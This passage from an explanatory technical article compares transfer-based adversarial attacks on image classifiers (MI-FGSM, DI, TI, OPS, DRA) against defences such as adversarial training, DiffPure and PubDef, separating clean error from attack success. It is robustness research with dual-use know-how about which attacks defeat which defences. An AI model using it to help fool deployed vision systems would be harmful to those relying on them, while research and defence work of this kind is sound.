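| Random resizing and padding | 5.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 2.0% | 84.5% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 78.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 85.5% | 78.4% |

On the adversarially trained model, DI accounts for only 0.7 of the 22.9 points of apparent success, and the plain attack accounts for none. The rest is the model's own error on clean images, even though four undefended networks had classified all these images correctly. Subtracting clean error also cuts DiffPure's figures by about half.

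Random resizing and padding did very badly here. The plain attack fooled it more often than it fooled any undefended target, which suggests that the defence was applied to the surrogate, ResNet-50. If so, the random layers gave ResNet-50 little protection against perturbations computed on that same network, once these were much larger than the minimal perturbations of 2017.

Almost all attacks on the adversarially trained model had success rates of 26.0% or lower, but one that used an adversarially trained surrogate reached 62.0%. Part of the model's resistance may therefore come from its gradients being unlike those of ordinary surrogates.

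### The 2026 benchmark's defended targets

Wang and colleagues also ran the benchmark's attacks on five defences. DeCoWA, one of the best input-transformation attacks, applies small elastic distortions to the image. The benchmark gives no results for unaltered images, but the lowest success rate of any untargeted attack on a defence is a rough upper limit on its clean error, since attacks seldom correct more mistakes than they cause:

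| Attack | Adversarial training | Guided denoiser | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of any attack | 38.4% | 1.4% | 26.2% | 15.3% | 8.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| DI | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| TI | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| Gradient Relevance Attack | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| DeCoWA | 50.5% | 90.1% | 43.1% | 77.5% | 41.3% |
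| L2T | 48.6% | 85.5% | 39.6% | 80.2% | 42.1% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

If the adversarially trained model's clean error is close to 38.4%, MI-FGSM adds only about two points to it after NRP, and the Gradient Relevance Attack adds about 11. The model seems the easiest to fool in the MI-FGSM row, but most of its error there would be present without an attack.

The true clean error may be somewhat lower. The benchmark cites *Fast is better than free* for this model, and *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports 67.8% clean accuracy, or 32.2% error, for a ResNet-50 trained by the same method with a limit of 2. A ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), trained by a related method, had 39.8% error. Those figures come from different images, so they give only a plausible range. If the clean error is between 32.2% and 38.4%, the attack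 accounts for 11 to 18 of the 49.7 points, or roughly a quarter to a third of the Gradient Relevance Attack's success.

The difference in error between two attacks on the same defence does not depend on that defence's clean error. Replacing MI-FGSM with the Gradient Relevance Attack raised the error by 55.7 percentage points on the denoiser, 28.0 on DiffPure and 9.1 on the adversarially trained model. These increases represent 68%, 32% and 15% of the images that each defence still classified correctly under MI-FGSM. Adversarial training therefore resists the stronger attack best of the three, although its total error under MI-FGSM is the highest.

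The denoiser gives less protection against stronger attacks, and almost none against OPS. MI-FGSM fooled the denoiser 17.9% of the time, compared with 37.4% for an undefended Inception-v3. The corresponding rates were 73.6% and 81.9% for the Gradient Relevance Attack, and 98.1% and 98.7% for OPS.

TI helps much more than DI against DiffPure and randomised smoothing, although it does worse than DI on every undefended target. Both defences rely on Gaussian noise, which hides fine patterns better than coarse ones, so a smoothed perturbation should survive better. In the comparison by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, TI did no better than DI against DiffPure, but their version appears to have shifted the image instead of blurring the gradient. TI's advantage against these defences therefore probably comes from the blur.

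OPS is the only transformation attack in the benchmark that fools all five defences on more than 60% of images. Changing the surrogate can work even better. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of natural images, fooled the adversarially trained model on 70.8% of images and randomised smoothing on 85.7%.

Targeted attacks provide a check, because a model almost never gives an unaltered image the attacker's chosen label. L2T produced the chosen label on 86.8% of images against the denoiser, but on at most 2.9% against each of the other four defences. Oddly, OPS succeeded on 45.2% against the adversarially trained model, about twice its average of 23.7% on undefended targets. Wang and colleagues conclude that all these attacks have limited effect against defences, but this overlooks the OPS result.

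### Training against attacks from public models

An attacker with few resources will probably download a surrogate instead of training one. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed the *PubDef* defence for this case. They assume the attacker can use any public model for the same task but cannot train a new one or send the target many queries. The defender keeps the target's weights secret and blocks repeated queries by other means.

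The defender first computes perturbed images on a few public models and then trains the target on them:

minimise L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y)

Here L is the training loss, f is the target, xᵢ is the image perturbed by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the perturbed images do not depend on the network being trained, so the defender can compute them once, in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that, for 50 passes over the data, this takes about half as much computation as adversarial training.

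The defence trains on a few public models chosen to cover different kinds, rather than on as many as possible. For CIFAR-10, it uses one ordinary model, two models with different forms of adversarial training, and one trained to cope with corruptions such as blur and noise. Training on all 24 available models raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. For ImageNet, it uses three models because no suitable model was found for one of the kinds.

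Sitawarin and colleagues then attacked the ImageNet model with every combination of 24 surrogates and 11 attack methods and reported the worst result:

| ImageNet model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while adversarial training lowers it by 17.4. The strongest attack on PubDef combined DI, TI and Admix with a form of momentum. PubDef was trained only on perturbations from a plain iterative attack on the three chosen models, but its accuracy was only 7.6 points lower against the strongest of the other attacks than against the ones used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues take this as a sign that transferred perturbations are more alike than the variety of methods suggests.

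The result holds for small perturbations. PubDef's ImageNet tests used a perturbation limit of 4. In the comparison by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, at a limit of 16, DI fooled PubDef on 85.5% of images and the best attack fooled it on 99.3%. PubDef misclassified only 4.6% of clean images in that comparison, so the attacks caused nearly all of these errors.

Sitawarin and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the defence and can choose the best surrogate and method from their list. On CIFAR-10, they also tried attacks computed on four public models at once, but these did no better than the best single surrogate. An informed attacker with more resources could instead train a second network by the PubDef recipe and use it as the surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a privately trained surrogate might bypass the defence. Adversarially trained surrogates are highly successful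 against adversarially trained targets, which suggests that a PubDef-trained surrogate would be a demanding test.

### Resistance to transfer and white-box robustness

A transfer attack tries only the perturbation that the surrogate produces. If that perturbation is r and the limit is ε, then

max J(x + r′, y) ≥ J(x + r, y)

where the maximum is over all perturbations r′ within the limit. The loss under the transferred perturbation is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. If it is high, the target is vulnerable. If it is low, another perturbation within the same limit may still fool the target, and an attacker with the target's own gradients is much more likely to find it.

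PubDef is a defence against transferred examples, but a white-box attack with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. An attacker without the weights can get close to this by querying the target and using its responses. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 1,000 queries cut accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the input, an existing defence against such queries, kept accuracy at 79.8% under this attack but lowered clean accuracy to 88.9%.

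Transfer tests also overstate the robustness of adversarially trained models, even though adversarial training is designed for white-box attacks. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, a 50-step white-box attack with a perturbation limit of 2 reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 mentioned above to 45.6%. In the benchmark, the Gradient Relevance Attack, with a limit of 16, reduced the accuracy of a model trained by the same method to 50.3%. The test images differ, but a white-box attacker evidently needs far smaller changes to reduce accuracy to a similar level.

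Training with a single-step attack does not guarantee robustness either, because the network may learn to resist little besides that attack. In the same study, the network trained this way for a limit of 4 had 66.8% accuracy on clean inputs but only 0.13% under the 50-step attack.

Transferred examples can help check white-box results. If a transferred perturbation fools a defended model on an image where a white-box attack with the same perturbation limit failed, the white-box attack was not strong enough. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues make this kind of argument about DiffPure, whose developers had reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training. They conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security and needs more careful evaluation. Showing that the original white-box tests missed adversarial examples would require comparing the two kinds of attack on the same images and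 at the same perturbation limit.
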